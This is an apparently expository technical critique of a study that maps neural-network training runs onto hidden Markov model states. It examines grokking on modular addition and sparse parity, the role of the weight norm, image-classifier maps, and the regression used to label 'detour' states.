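In sparse parity, the network receives 40 random bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. Hu and colleagues describe the operation as AND, presumably by mistake, since they were replicating the parity task of Barak and colleagues. Under AND, a network could be right seven times out of eight by always outputting 0. They trained a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on 1,000 strings and tested it on another 100. The three bits are one of 9,880 possible combinations. Because there are over a trillion possible strings, memorising the training strings does not help with the test strings.

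Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on each task, one per seed.

### Three routes through modular addition

All 40 modular-addition runs start in state 1 and reach a low loss in state 3, but they take different paths. Hu and colleagues feature three of these paths and give the following figures for the first move out of state 1. The convergence epoch is the first epoch in which accuracy on unseen pairs passes 90%.

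| First move | Featured path | Runs | Change in mean $L_2$ norm | Mean convergence epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 2 | −1.68 | 1,810 ± 71.5 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 34 | −0.59 | 2,950 ± 104 |
| 1 → 5 | 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | 4 | −2.08 | 5,450 ± 313 |

The runs with the shortest path generalise fastest, and those with the longest path generalise slowest. The fastest runs, however, have the middle-sized drop in the norm, and runs with a smaller or larger drop take longer. Hu and colleagues call the middle drop "just-right" and say it is correlated with the quickest onset of generalisation. The $L_1$ norm has the same pattern (drops of 1.83, 0.88 and 2.25 in the order of the table), but this isn't independent evidence.

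The map shows a direct route that a smaller study would probably have missed, since only two of the 40 seeds took it. A random sample of five of these seeds would have had a 76% chance of including neither. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend studying many seeds, because the unusual runs can be the most informative.

The "just-right" reading is much less secure. There are only three routes, so even if the size of the drop had nothing to do with speed, the middle drop would fall on the fastest route by chance one time in three. Only two runs took the fast route. Hu and colleagues don't define the ± figures in their table, but if 104 is a standard error, individual runs on the usual route have a standard deviation of about 600 epochs, and a few of those 34 runs may have been as fast as the two on the fast route.

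Every run ends up in state 3, whose mean $L_2$ norm is 1.68 below that of state 1, so the "just-right" drop is the total drop that all 40 runs eventually make. The two fast runs make it in one move, the usual runs make it in two, and the four slow runs overshoot and come back. More simply, the finding is that runs generalise sooner when they go straight to the state in which runs generalise, which is close to true by definition.

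Scaling causes a further problem, because the time a run takes to generalise affects how large its drop looks. Suppose a run's norm has one value before generalisation and a lower value afterwards. If the run spends a fraction $p$ of its checkpoints at the higher value, the drop in standard deviations is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, whatever the two values are. That is 2.0 for a run that spends half its checkpoints at each level, but 3.3 for a run that drops after a tenth of them. Real norms change more gradually, and the state means pool many runs, so one can't work out how much this matters in the published map. Still, the drop isn't a clean measurement of something that happens first and then affects the timing. Hu and colleagues write that the epoch of generalisation depends on how fast the norm falls after memorisation, but the table contains only differences between averages, not speeds.

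### Sparse parity

On sparse parity, the runs again split at the first transition in the map. Fast runs go directly from state 2 to state 5, and slow runs go through state 0 on the way. Hu and colleagues report that the $L_2$ norm falls on the fast route and rises on the first step of the slow one. They take this as a second case in which an early change in the norm is correlated with the speed of generalisation.

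Hu and colleagues report in their workshop poster that the $L_2$ norm rises by 0.11 standard deviations from state 2 to state 0 and falls by 0.19 from state 2 to state 5. They count 39 runs on the first transition and one on the second, so only one run took the fast path for this task. The poster and the published paper list identical regression coefficients for sparse parity, so the published map very likely comes from the same fitted model.

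| Transition | Runs | $L_2$ | $L_1$ | $L_1/L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 0 | 39 | +0.11 | −0.61 | −0.32 |
| 2 → 5 | 1 | −0.19 | −1.01 | −0.54 |

Both changes in the $L_2$ norm are small. The poster ranks that norm first because it uses the old importance score. The $L_1$ norm changes several times as much, and both it and the ratio $L_1/L_2$ fall on both routes. The weights therefore become more concentrated in all 40 runs, which makes sense for a task in which 37 of the 40 inputs are irrelevant. The one fast run goes further in the same direction in its first move.

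The two tasks also don't support the same rule. A drop can be too large in modular addition, but nothing indicates that a larger drop would have been worse in sparse parity, where there is both a rise and a drop.

### States and phase transitions

Hu and colleagues compared the modular-addition states with the two known transitions in the loss, memorisation and generalisation. Generalisation matches the states well, since runs reach low validation loss in state 3. Memorisation has no state boundary of its own, because the training loss falls to nearly zero and the validation loss rises while the runs are still in state 1.

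The HMM receives weight statistics, and memorisation is over early in the run. If memorisation takes up only a few checkpoints, a separate state for it would raise the likelihood too little to offset the BIC penalty for the extra parameters. State 1 can have an emission distribution broad enough to cover both the initial weights and the memorising weights. In the 2025 tutorial, an HMM fitted to a modular-addition run did have a phase that roughly matched memorisation, so whether memorisation gets its own state depends on the fit.

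A researcher who looked for phase transitions only at the boundaries between states would have missed one of the two best-known transitions in this field. A researcher could also mistake a boundary for a phase transition. The norm rises by 1.49 standard deviations at the boundary from state 5 to state 2, but neither of the two known transitions happens there.

### Comparison with the three phases

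Nanda and colleagues found their three phases by working backwards from the finished network. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score built from five cosines:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

At the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. The network needs several frequencies because one alone barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn. With all five frequencies and equal weights $\alpha_k$, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

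The restricted loss keeps only these frequencies, and the excluded loss removes only these, measured on the training pairs. Their movements define the phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

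The rise in excluded loss shows that the network has begun to calculate answers it previously memorized. It still gets the training pairs right, but removing the five frequencies now worsens its performance. This shift goes on for 8,000 epochs without any visible change in the training or test loss.

The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, and Nanda and colleagues link each phase to an inflection in the norm. An HMM fitted to norms therefore has some chance of finding the phases without any information about cosines. On the usual path, a run leaves state 1 after memorising, and its mean norm falls by 0.59 when it enters state 2 and by another 1.09 when it enters state 3. States 2 and 3 could correspond to circuit formation and cleanup.

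The other two routes are evidence against that reading. The two fast runs skip state 2 but still generalise, so they must have built some mechanism that works on unseen pairs, and skipping the state can't mean skipping circuit formation. The four slow runs pass through a low-norm state and then return to a higher norm, which matches none of the three phases. The 14 metrics omit the restricted and excluded losses and the embedding matrix, where the waves begin, so the map doesn't show when the mechanism forms in any of these runs.

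The HMM adds a comparison between seeds. Nanda and colleagues traced the phases in one main network and checked that their findings held for others, but they didn't set out to explain why some seeds take longer. The map at least separates four runs whose weights changed in an unusual way, and a natural next step would be to compute the restricted loss for those four.

### Does the weight norm control grokking?

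The "just-right" drop resembles the explanation in *Omnigrok*. Liu and colleagues held the weight norm fixed at different values, let only the direction of the weights adapt, and compared the training and test losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high below a critical value and low above it. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum in a middle region they call the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with a large norm can fit the training data long before weight decay shrinks its weights into this zone. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the decay alone would halve the norm about every 700 steps. According to Hu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues removed grokking from algorithmic tasks by keeping the weights within a ball of fixed norm during training.

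Hu and colleagues say that their result aligns with this hypothesis. But the Goldilocks zone is a range of actual norms, and the scaling within each run removes that information, so the map can't confirm or refute the hypothesis.

Two papers from 2025 show that grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm. The more thorough one, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025), investigates why networks trained on small datasets usually fail to grok without weight decay. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by scaling up all its output scores, which doesn't change its answers. Gradient updates then point mostly along the existing weights and make them grow. Eventually the arithmetic fails, because in 32-bit floating point, adding anything smaller than $2^{-23}$ to 1 leaves 1. When the correct score leads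 the others by about 16, the computed loss is therefore exactly zero and the correct answer no longer contributes a gradient.

Prieto and colleagues tested this with two changes. First, they replaced the exponential in the loss function with a function that grows linearly for positive scores, which avoids the rounding problem. Networks then grokked without weight decay on three common tasks, including sparse parity, while their weight norm increased substantially. In the second test, they made the optimiser discard the part of the gradient that points along the weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts the useless growth. It also makes the norm fall, so the falling norm and the generalisation would have a common cause.

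*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same basic result without a new loss function. Networks trained on modular addition and subtraction with the Adam optimiser and no weight decay grokked while their $L_2$ norm rose continuously.

Neither result contradicts the training map, because Hu and colleagues used strong weight decay in all 40 runs. The best evidence on grokking with strong weight decay comes from *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026). They trained small networks on modular addition and began by recording the weight norm at the moment of grokking. For addition modulo 59, the norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the data used for training rose from 30% to 65%. With stronger weight decay, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold but left the norm at about 49.

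That looks like a threshold, and an observational study would have stopped there. Truong and colleagues then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple $\rho$ of this critical value throughout training. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but the time they needed grew exponentially:

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.5$$

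Holding the norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubles the time to grok. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the optimiser soon brought the norm back. For an attention model without layer normalisation, which is the closest match to Hu and colleagues' network, $\alpha$ was about 15, so a 10% higher norm makes the delay about 4.5 times as long. Layer normalisation changed the effect, because with it the overall size of the weights no longer determines the size of the network's outputs.

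The "effective learning rate" explanation, which Truong and colleagues attribute to Lyle and colleagues, is that a larger norm makes each step smaller relative to the weights. This effect seems far too small to double the delay, because a 10% higher norm reduces the relative step by only about 10%, and changing the learning rate itself made only about a twofold difference in their experiments. Prieto and colleagues' mechanism fits better. In it, larger weights give larger output scores, a smaller loss and a weaker gradient, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

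This law makes half of the "just-right" reading more plausible. A run whose norm falls only a little should take longer, and the usual route has a smaller first drop than the fast one. It is harder to explain why too large a drop would also slow grokking. Within the range that Truong and colleagues tested, a lower norm meant faster grokking, so runs with a drop of 2.08 should have grokked sooner than those with a drop of 1.68, but they were by far the slowest. Truong and colleagues did find a minimum workable norm for their smallest task, and the L-shaped training loss in *Omnigrok* also implies one. The weights in the four slow runs may have shrunk until the networks no longer fitted the training data and then had to grow back, which would explain the later rise in their norm. Their training loss in state 5 would show whether that happened. If it stayed near zero, the large drop is more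 likely a side effect of the scaling or of some other difference between the seeds.

The raw norms would allow another test. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), a theoretical paper from the same group, derives how long the delay should last when the norm is free to shrink:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

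Here $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights after memorisation and after generalisation, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the optimiser shrinks the weights, which is at least the learning rate times the weight decay. Across 293 runs, including both tasks discussed here, the delay correlated with the logarithm of the norm ratio at 0.91. Hu and colleagues' 40 runs share one learning rate and one weight decay, yet the slow group took three times as long as the fast one. If $\gamma$ is about the same for every seed and memorisation is quick, the logarithm has to be three times as large for the slow group. For example, if the norm shrinks by a factor of 1.3 in a fast run, it would have to shrink by a factor of 2.2 in a slow one. Anyone with the saved checkpoints could look for such a big difference between seeds.

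The same group has also published evidence that a collapse in spectral entropy is closer to the cause than the norm is. Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network's internal representation is spread over its available directions. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a control experiment that matched the norms (n = 30), and argues from it that this collapse is the immediate signal before generalisation. The norm could still affect how quickly the process happens. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives a similar account, describing grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, in which weight decay favours whichever achieves its result with smaller weights.

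The evidence that the norm controls grokking is weaker for sparse parity. Truong and colleagues again found that networks grok at a consistent norm, but holding the norm higher didn't reliably delay grokking the way it did in modular addition. Prieto and colleagues saw networks grok on sparse parity while the norm grew. Given these results, a fall of 0.19 standard deviations in one run out of 40 is weak evidence that the $L_2$ norm determines how soon a network learns parity.

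## Image classifiers, and changing the setup to add or remove forks

The training maps fork for both grokking tasks, arithmetic and parity, so something in the tasks themselves might make runs with different seeds diverge. Hu and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in image classifiers, but those runs were much more alike. They then changed how the networks were built and trained, while keeping the task the same, to see whether forks would appear or disappear.

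### Linear maps

Hu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, and a network with one hidden layer of 800 neurons on MNIST. They used 40 seeds for each. Both maps are linear, meaning that all 40 runs on a task pass through the same states in the same order, with slight differences in how long they stay in each.

The $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms rise at every transition on CIFAR-100 and at the three MNIST transitions that Hu and colleagues list. The optimiser, learning rate and weight decay are the same as for modular addition, where the norm falls, so strong weight decay alone doesn't determine which way the norm moves. The August 2023 version of the paper gives the changes in both norms, in standard deviations:

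| Task | Transition | $L_2$ | $L_1$ | Equal slices of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 → 1 | +0.64 | +0.62 | +0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 → 3 | +0.77 | +0.76 | +0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 → 2 | +0.80 | +0.81 | +0.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 → 0 | +0.73 | +0.73 | +0.69 |
| MNIST | 3 → 4 | +0.62 | +0.61 | +0.58 |
| MNIST | 0 → 2 | +0.69 | +0.70 | +0.58 |
| MNIST | 5 → 1 | +0.46 | +0.48 | +0.58 |

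Hu and colleagues don't make the comparison in the last column. If a metric rises in a straight line over a run, its scaled values span $2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$ standard deviations. Cutting that line into $K$ equal pieces puts the means of neighbouring pieces $3.46/K$ apart, which is 0.69 for the five CIFAR-100 states and 0.58 for the six MNIST states. The real changes are close to these values, so the states look more like slices of steady growth than distinct stages.

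Steady growth would also explain why the maps are linear. If the metrics keep rising in every run, every run has to pass through the slices in the same order. The maps are therefore reasonable evidence that the runs have a common shape, but weak evidence that learning to classify images happens in five or six steps.

### Taking the stabilisers out of ResNet18

ResNet18 normally has two components that make it easier to train. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Residual connections add the input of a block of layers to its output, which lets gradients bypass the block. Hu and colleagues removed both and trained the altered network on CIFAR-100 with 40 seeds.

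The new map forks at state 3, where every run starts:

| Transition | Runs | Labelled changes | Mean convergence step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 | 29 | $\mu(\lambda)$ −0.17, $L_1$ −0.18, $L_1/L_2$ −2.12 | 3,530 ± 460 |
| 3 → 1 | 12 | $\mu(\lambda)$ +0.67, $L_2$ +0.74, $L_1$ +0.63 | 7,260 ± 3,010 |

The counts add up to 41 because a run can go from state 3 to state 1, return to state 3 and then leave for state 2. If all 40 runs left state 3 by one of these two arrows, exactly one run took both.

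Whether the second route is clearly slower depends on what the ± figures represent, which Hu and colleagues again don't say. If 3,010 is a standard error, the standard deviation among those 12 runs is about 10,400 steps, which is more than their mean. One or two extremely slow runs would then account for most of the difference, and the gap of 3,730 steps between the routes would be only 1.2 times its standard error. If 3,010 is a standard deviation, the gap is more than four times its standard error, and the second route is clearly slower. Their regression of convergence time on the time each run spends in each state is better evidence of a link, since it explains about 90% of the variation.

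Removing the two components also made the network less accurate. Hu and colleagues set each convergence threshold slightly below the best accuracy that the networks reached, so the threshold was 60% for the normal ResNet18 and 40% for the altered one. The convergence times for the two setups are therefore times to reach different accuracies.

A metric doesn't have a fixed meaning, even for the same task and nearly the same architecture. In the altered network, an early rise of 0.74 in the $L_2$ norm marks the slow route at the fork, but every run of the normal network begins with a rise of 0.64 and nothing goes wrong, so a rising norm can't be a general sign of trouble.

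### Putting layer normalisation back

Hu and colleagues then tried to remove the forks from modular addition. They added the layer normalisation that the original transformer lacked and cut the batch size from 2,048 pairs to 256. The network then converged about 30 times faster. The new map has three states, which all 40 runs visit in the order 0, 2, 1. The networks memorise in state 0 and generalise in state 2, so the map still separates the two phase transitions, although the long delay between them is gone.

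The caption of this map attributes the change to layer normalisation and "a lower learning rate", but the text and the hyperparameter table both describe a smaller batch, and the table lists only one learning rate. The caption is probably a mistake, but the discrepancy matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because a lower learning rate would normally slow training.

Hu and colleagues also don't say whether the factor of 30 is in epochs or updates. An epoch takes two updates with the large batch but 15 with the small one. If they counted epochs, as they do for the original network, the new network needed only about four times fewer updates, and the other factor of 7.5 comes from fitting more updates into each epoch. More updates per epoch also mean more weight decay per epoch. At these settings, weight decay alone would halve the weights about every 350 epochs with the large batch, but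 about every 46 with the small one. If they counted updates, the improvement is much more impressive. A plot of accuracy against the number of updates would show which they counted.

The map is also linear partly because its HMM has only three states, which leave fewer places to fork than six. A useful check would be to fit a three-state HMM to the original runs and see whether their forks remain.

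Even with these doubts, the two interventions support the main conclusion Hu and colleagues draw from them, that sensitivity to the seed needn't be a property of the task. CIFAR-100 produces a linear map with one architecture and a forked map with another, and modular addition also produces both. Hu and colleagues softened their wording on grokking between versions of the paper. In August 2023 they wrote that the data and the training choices both cause it, but in December they wrote that training choices can "amplify or minimize" it.

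They also suggest that a researcher choosing hyperparameters could train a few seeds briefly and reject settings in which the runs already differ, since the runs diverge early. More seeds make this check more reliable. Three seeds drawn from the 40 altered ResNet18 runs would have about a one-in-three chance of including none of the 12 that took the slow route, while five seeds would have a 15% chance.

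### The sharp-landscape conjecture

A loss landscape is the loss viewed as a function of the weights. It is sharp where its slope changes quickly as the weights move, and flat or smooth where it changes slowly. Hu and colleagues conjecture that a sharp landscape causes grokking. They cite earlier studies that found that batch normalisation and residual connections make the landscape smoother, and that small batches lead to flatter solutions. On this account, their changes made the landscape sharper for ResNet18 and smoother for the transformer.

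A simple case shows why sharpness could also make runs diverge. Suppose that two runs differ slightly along one direction in which the loss is a parabola with curvature $h$. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent changes the difference $\delta$ between them to

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,\delta_t$$

If $\eta h = 0.5$, the difference halves at every step and the runs come together. If $\eta h = 2.1$, it changes sign and grows by 10% at every step, reaching almost 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps. Real losses aren't parabolas, and the AdamW optimiser that Hu and colleagues used rescales the step for each weight, so the exact threshold doesn't apply to their runs. But the example makes it plausible that small differences between seeds matter more in a sharp landscape.

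The conjecture conflates the smoothness of the loss landscape along the training path, which affects whether training is stable, with the flatness of the final solution, which researchers have long linked to generalisation. A run can have one without the other. The studies of normalisation concern smoothness along the path, while the study of batch size concerns the final solution, and Hu and colleagues cite it for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, not AdamW. They didn't measure sharpness in any of their own runs.

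Later experiments have mostly tested the flatness of solutions, with mixed results. Han (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, penalised networks for reaching flat solutions. The networks generalised late, which resembled grokking, even with architectures and datasets that don't usually produce it. This supports the conjecture, because making solutions sharper caused the delay. Han also tested neural collapse, in which a network's representations of each class shrink towards a single point. Encouraging or preventing it made no difference to how well the networks generalised.

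*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) reports experiments on language, vision and modular arithmetic in which some networks reached flat solutions but had only memorised, and many generalised with sharp ones. Flatness was still related to how quickly networks generalised, and encouraging it could speed them up. So flatness seems neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. A weaker version of the conjecture is still possible, in which a sharp landscape lengthens the delay but is only one of several things that affect it.

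Sharpness is also awkward to measure, especially when comparing networks with and without normalisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that, by many measures, one can make a solution look arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network does. For example, if a normalisation layer cancels the scale of the weights before it, doubling those weights leaves the loss unchanged but divides its curvature with respect to them by four. A researcher who compared the curvature of Hu and colleagues' two transformers could therefore mistake a difference in weight size for a difference in smoothness.

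Layer normalisation could also speed up grokking for reasons unrelated to smoothness. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that moving it to different positions in a one-layer transformer changes how the network groks modular addition, and attributes this to a change in the kinds of solution the network tends to learn. Controlling the size of the network's signals may be enough by itself to speed up grokking. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes forcing the vector passed between a transformer's layers to have a fixed length, and claims that its architectural changes eliminate the memorisation phase instead of shortening it.

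The most direct test of the conjecture would be to keep the setup unchanged and measure curvature at the saved checkpoints of Hu and colleagues' 40 original transformers. These runs share an architecture and a batch size but generalise at very different times, so the test would avoid most of the problem of comparing different architectures. If sharpness explains the difference in timing, the slow runs should pass through sharper regions before they generalise.

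### Does visiting a state cause the delay?

Hu and colleagues call some of the states on slow routes detour states, and write that avoiding them can speed up generalisation. Their interventions don't test this causal claim. When they changed the architecture or the batch size, both the map of states and the convergence times changed. The new setup could have affected each separately, without the states influencing the timing.

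Hu and colleagues fitted a new HMM to each set of runs, so state 2 in the stabilised map is a different state from state 2 in the original one. It would be wrong to say that runs in the new setup skipped an old detour state, because the new HMM doesn't contain the old states.

Stabilising a transformer may also change the underlying process, not just speed it up. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) tracks how a network's embeddings compress into fewer dimensions around the time of grokking. In a transformer, 87% of the compression came before grokking without layer normalisation, but only 25% did with it, so adding layer normalisation changed the order of events inside the network.

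Comparing seeds within one setup avoids these problems, but an unlucky set of initial weights could both send a run into a particular state and make it slow, in which case the state would be a symptom rather than the cause. In the altered ResNet18, some runs stagnate for many updates before they generalise, and a state that covers the stagnant checkpoints is just a label for the delay.

To test whether visiting state 5 delays generalisation or the seed has already determined the timing, a researcher would have to change a run's state while keeping its setup and history the same. In modular addition, they could take a checkpoint from just before the run leaves state 1 and make three copies of the weights and the optimiser's internal variables. They would leave the first copy unchanged. In the second, they would adjust the weights until the original HMM assigned them to state 5, the first stop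 on the slowest route. They would change the third copy's weights by the same amount in a random direction. All three would train on the same batches in the same order. If visiting state 5 causes the delay, the second copy should generalise later than the other two. If the seed had already determined the timing, all three should generalise at about the same time.

To scale the metrics, the researcher could finish the original run first and use its means and standard deviations for every copy. Moving a copy into the state is harder, because many different sets of weights have the same 14 metrics. The change might also damage what the network has learned, and the copy would then be slow because it had to recover. The researcher should therefore check the training loss right after the change and try several ways of reaching the same state. If only some of them cause a delay, the state label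 doesn't explain it. The researcher could also move a slow run out of state 5, which should speed it up if the state causes the delay.

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) uses a similar branching design on language models. It takes ten checkpoints from each of three training runs, changes each checkpoint's weights slightly in three directions, and follows the 90 resulting pairs of continuations for 200 steps. Modular addition would need much longer continuations, since a typical run in Hu and colleagues' experiment took almost 6,000 updates to generalise. The design also needs many original runs, because branches from the same run aren't independent evidence about seeds.

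*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) is a better example of how to choose controls. It uses a one-layer transformer almost identical to Hu and colleagues' original and adds a loss term that encourages certain inputs to have similar representations. In one control, the term groups pairs of numbers by their difference, which a network can learn equally well but which is the wrong grouping for addition. Another control matches the weight norm, and the experiment leaves out layer normalisation, which would make the matched norms impossible to interpret. A branching test of detour states would also need to control for the norm, since most transitions on the modular-addition map involve large changes in it. Without a norm-matched copy, a change in timing after entering state 5 could be due to the norm alone, which Truong and colleagues found to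 matter on this task.

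## Detour states and the regression that identifies them

Hu and colleagues call a latent state a detour if it is optional, meaning that some runs converge without visiting it, and if it has a positive coefficient in a linear regression. The regression predicts each run's convergence time from the share of its checkpoints spent in each state. They take a positive coefficient to mean that a run takes longer to converge if it spends more time in that state.

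### Optional states

Hu and colleagues used a looser first condition in the August 2023 version, requiring only that some runs don't visit the state. A run that gets stuck early never reaches the later states, so one failed run could have caused all of them to be classed as optional, including the one in which the other runs generalise. The published definition counts only runs that converge.

A state counts as optional if even one run skips it. On sparse parity, one run skipped state 0. In modular addition, two runs skipped state 2 by going straight from state 1 to state 3. The usual route passes through both of these "detour" states.

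The condition also depends on the number of seeds. Suppose 2.5% of runs skip a certain state. A study with 10 seeds has a 22% chance of including such a run, a study with 40 seeds has a 64% chance, and a study with 200 seeds is almost certain to include one. A larger study will therefore tend to find more detour states, even if the networks behave the same way.

### The bag of states and the regression

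To relate a run's path to its convergence time, Hu and colleagues first reduce the path to a bag of states. For a run with $T$ checkpoints and latent states $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the share of state $k$ is

$$\hat P(k) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}(s_t = k)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(s_t = k)$ is 1 if checkpoint $t$ is in state $k$ and 0 otherwise. A run labelled 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 has a share of one third in each state, and so does a run labelled 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. The regression can't tell these two runs apart because the bag ignores order.

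Convergence time is the first step at which evaluation accuracy passes the setup's threshold. Hu and colleagues used thresholds of 60% for the normal ResNet18, 40% for the altered ResNet18, 90% for both grokking tasks and 97% for MNIST. The exact threshold should matter little in a grokking run, where accuracy jumps from low to nearly perfect. It matters more when accuracy climbs slowly, because lowering the threshold by a few points can then make the convergence time much earlier.

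The regression predicts the convergence time $c_i$ of run $i$ as a weighted sum of its shares:

$$\hat c_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, \hat P_i(k)$$

A fit may also include an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. Hu and colleagues recommend interpreting the coefficients $\beta_k$ only if the regression as a whole is statistically significant. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't make each coefficient reliable, because two states can make a regression highly significant while a third state's coefficient is indistinguishable from zero. Hu and colleagues don't publish standard errors for individual coefficients.

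The regression was proposed as a general way to interpret latent states. A researcher could replace convergence time with another outcome that varies between seeds, such as a measure of gender bias in a language model. The 2025 tutorial for ICLR leaves out both the regression and detour states, but it analyses only one run, and the regression needs many.

### Trajectory dissimilarity

Hu and colleagues also measure how much the runs in a setup differ from each other. Their trajectory dissimilarity is the average Wasserstein distance between the bags of states of two runs, taken over all pairs:

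$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} W(\hat P_i, \hat P_j)$$

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves.

This requires a distance between states, and Hu and colleagues don't say which one they use. The simplest choice is to put every two different states at distance 1. Then $W$ is the fraction of checkpoints that would have to change state for the two bags to match, and it can't exceed 1. Standard software would instead use the difference between state numbers if it received them as ordinary numbers. This would be a mistake, because the numbers are arbitrary. For example, if one run spends half its time in state 0 and half in state 1, and another spends half in state 0 and half in state 5, their distance would be 2. It would drop to 0.5 if state 5 had been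 numbered 2.

The altered ResNet18 has a dissimilarity of 0.806, which is high if the measure is the fraction of checkpoints at which two runs are in different states. About 28 of its runs took only the fast route and 12 took the slow one. Even if fast and slow runs were never in the same state at the same checkpoint, two runs on the same route would still have to be in different states at about two thirds of their checkpoints on average. That is possible, but differences between state numbers might have inflated the figure. The distance between the state means would be a better measure than either, because it would treat two states with similar metrics as close.

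### Results for the six setups

The table gives the published results, and its last column shows the $R^2$ expected by chance. $R^2$ is the fraction of the variation in convergence time that the regression explains.

| Setup | $R^2$ | p-value | Dissimilarity | Forks | $R^2$ by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.977 | < 0.001 | 0.496 | yes | 0.13 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 0.514 | < 0.001 | 0.038 | no | 0.05 |
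| CIFAR-100 | 0.094 | 0.469 | 0.028 | no | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 0.905 | < 0.001 | 0.806 | yes | 0.10 |
| Sparse parity | 0.961 | < 0.001 | 0.183 | yes | 0.13 |
| MNIST | 0.049 | 0.611 | 0.063 | no | 0.13 |

The three setups with forked maps have the three highest values of $R^2$ and the three highest dissimilarities. Hu and colleagues conclude that the regression is very accurate as long as the map forks. They list the coefficients for these three setups:

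| State | Modular addition | Sparse parity | CIFAR-100, destabilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.77 (detour) | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 1.20 (detour) |
| 2 | 1.19 (detour) | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.95 (detour) | 1.13 | |

The regression identifies four detour states: 2 and 5 in modular addition, 0 in sparse parity and 1 in the altered ResNet18. A linear map can't have a detour state because every run visits all of its states.

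In the altered ResNet18, all five coefficients are positive, so the second condition excludes no state, and state 1 is a detour only because some runs skip it. The starting state has a larger coefficient, but no run can skip it because every run starts there. More time can't mean slower convergence for every state, because a run that spends a larger share of its time in one state has to spend a smaller share in another.

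### What chance would give

Even useless predictors explain some variation when there are few runs. If $p$ free predictors (a count here, not a p-value) have nothing to do with the outcome, the average $R^2$ for $n$ runs is

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

With $n$ runs, the data vary around their mean in $n-1$ independent directions, and each predictor accounts for one of them. Six states give only five free predictors, since the other five shares determine the last. For 40 runs, the predictors therefore account for 5/39 of the directions, or about 0.13.

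The $R^2$ values are therefore no better than chance for the normal ResNet18 and MNIST, but far above chance for the three forked setups. With five runs and five states, as in the language-model experiment, the $R^2$ expected by chance is 1, so the regression would fit perfectly whatever the states were.

The stabilised transformer's map is linear, so all its runs take the same path, yet its $R^2$ of 0.514 is ten times the chance level. The time its runs spend in each state is clearly related to when they converge.

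With 40 runs and five free predictors, the MNIST $R^2$ of 0.049 should have a p-value of about 0.88, but the published value is 0.611. That value fits three free predictors, which could happen if two of the six states each took up a constant share across runs. In the workshop poster, Hu and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.154 and a p-value of 0.315 for MNIST, which do fit five. Neither result is significant, but the difference shows how much $R^2$ can vary between two analyses when the predictors explain little of the variance.

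### Why the fit is partly built in

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the regression isn't a forecast. The bag of states covers the whole run, including the checkpoints after convergence, so it exists only once the outcome is known. They are less careful in their discussion section, where they claim that the representation "can even be used to predict the iteration in which models converge."

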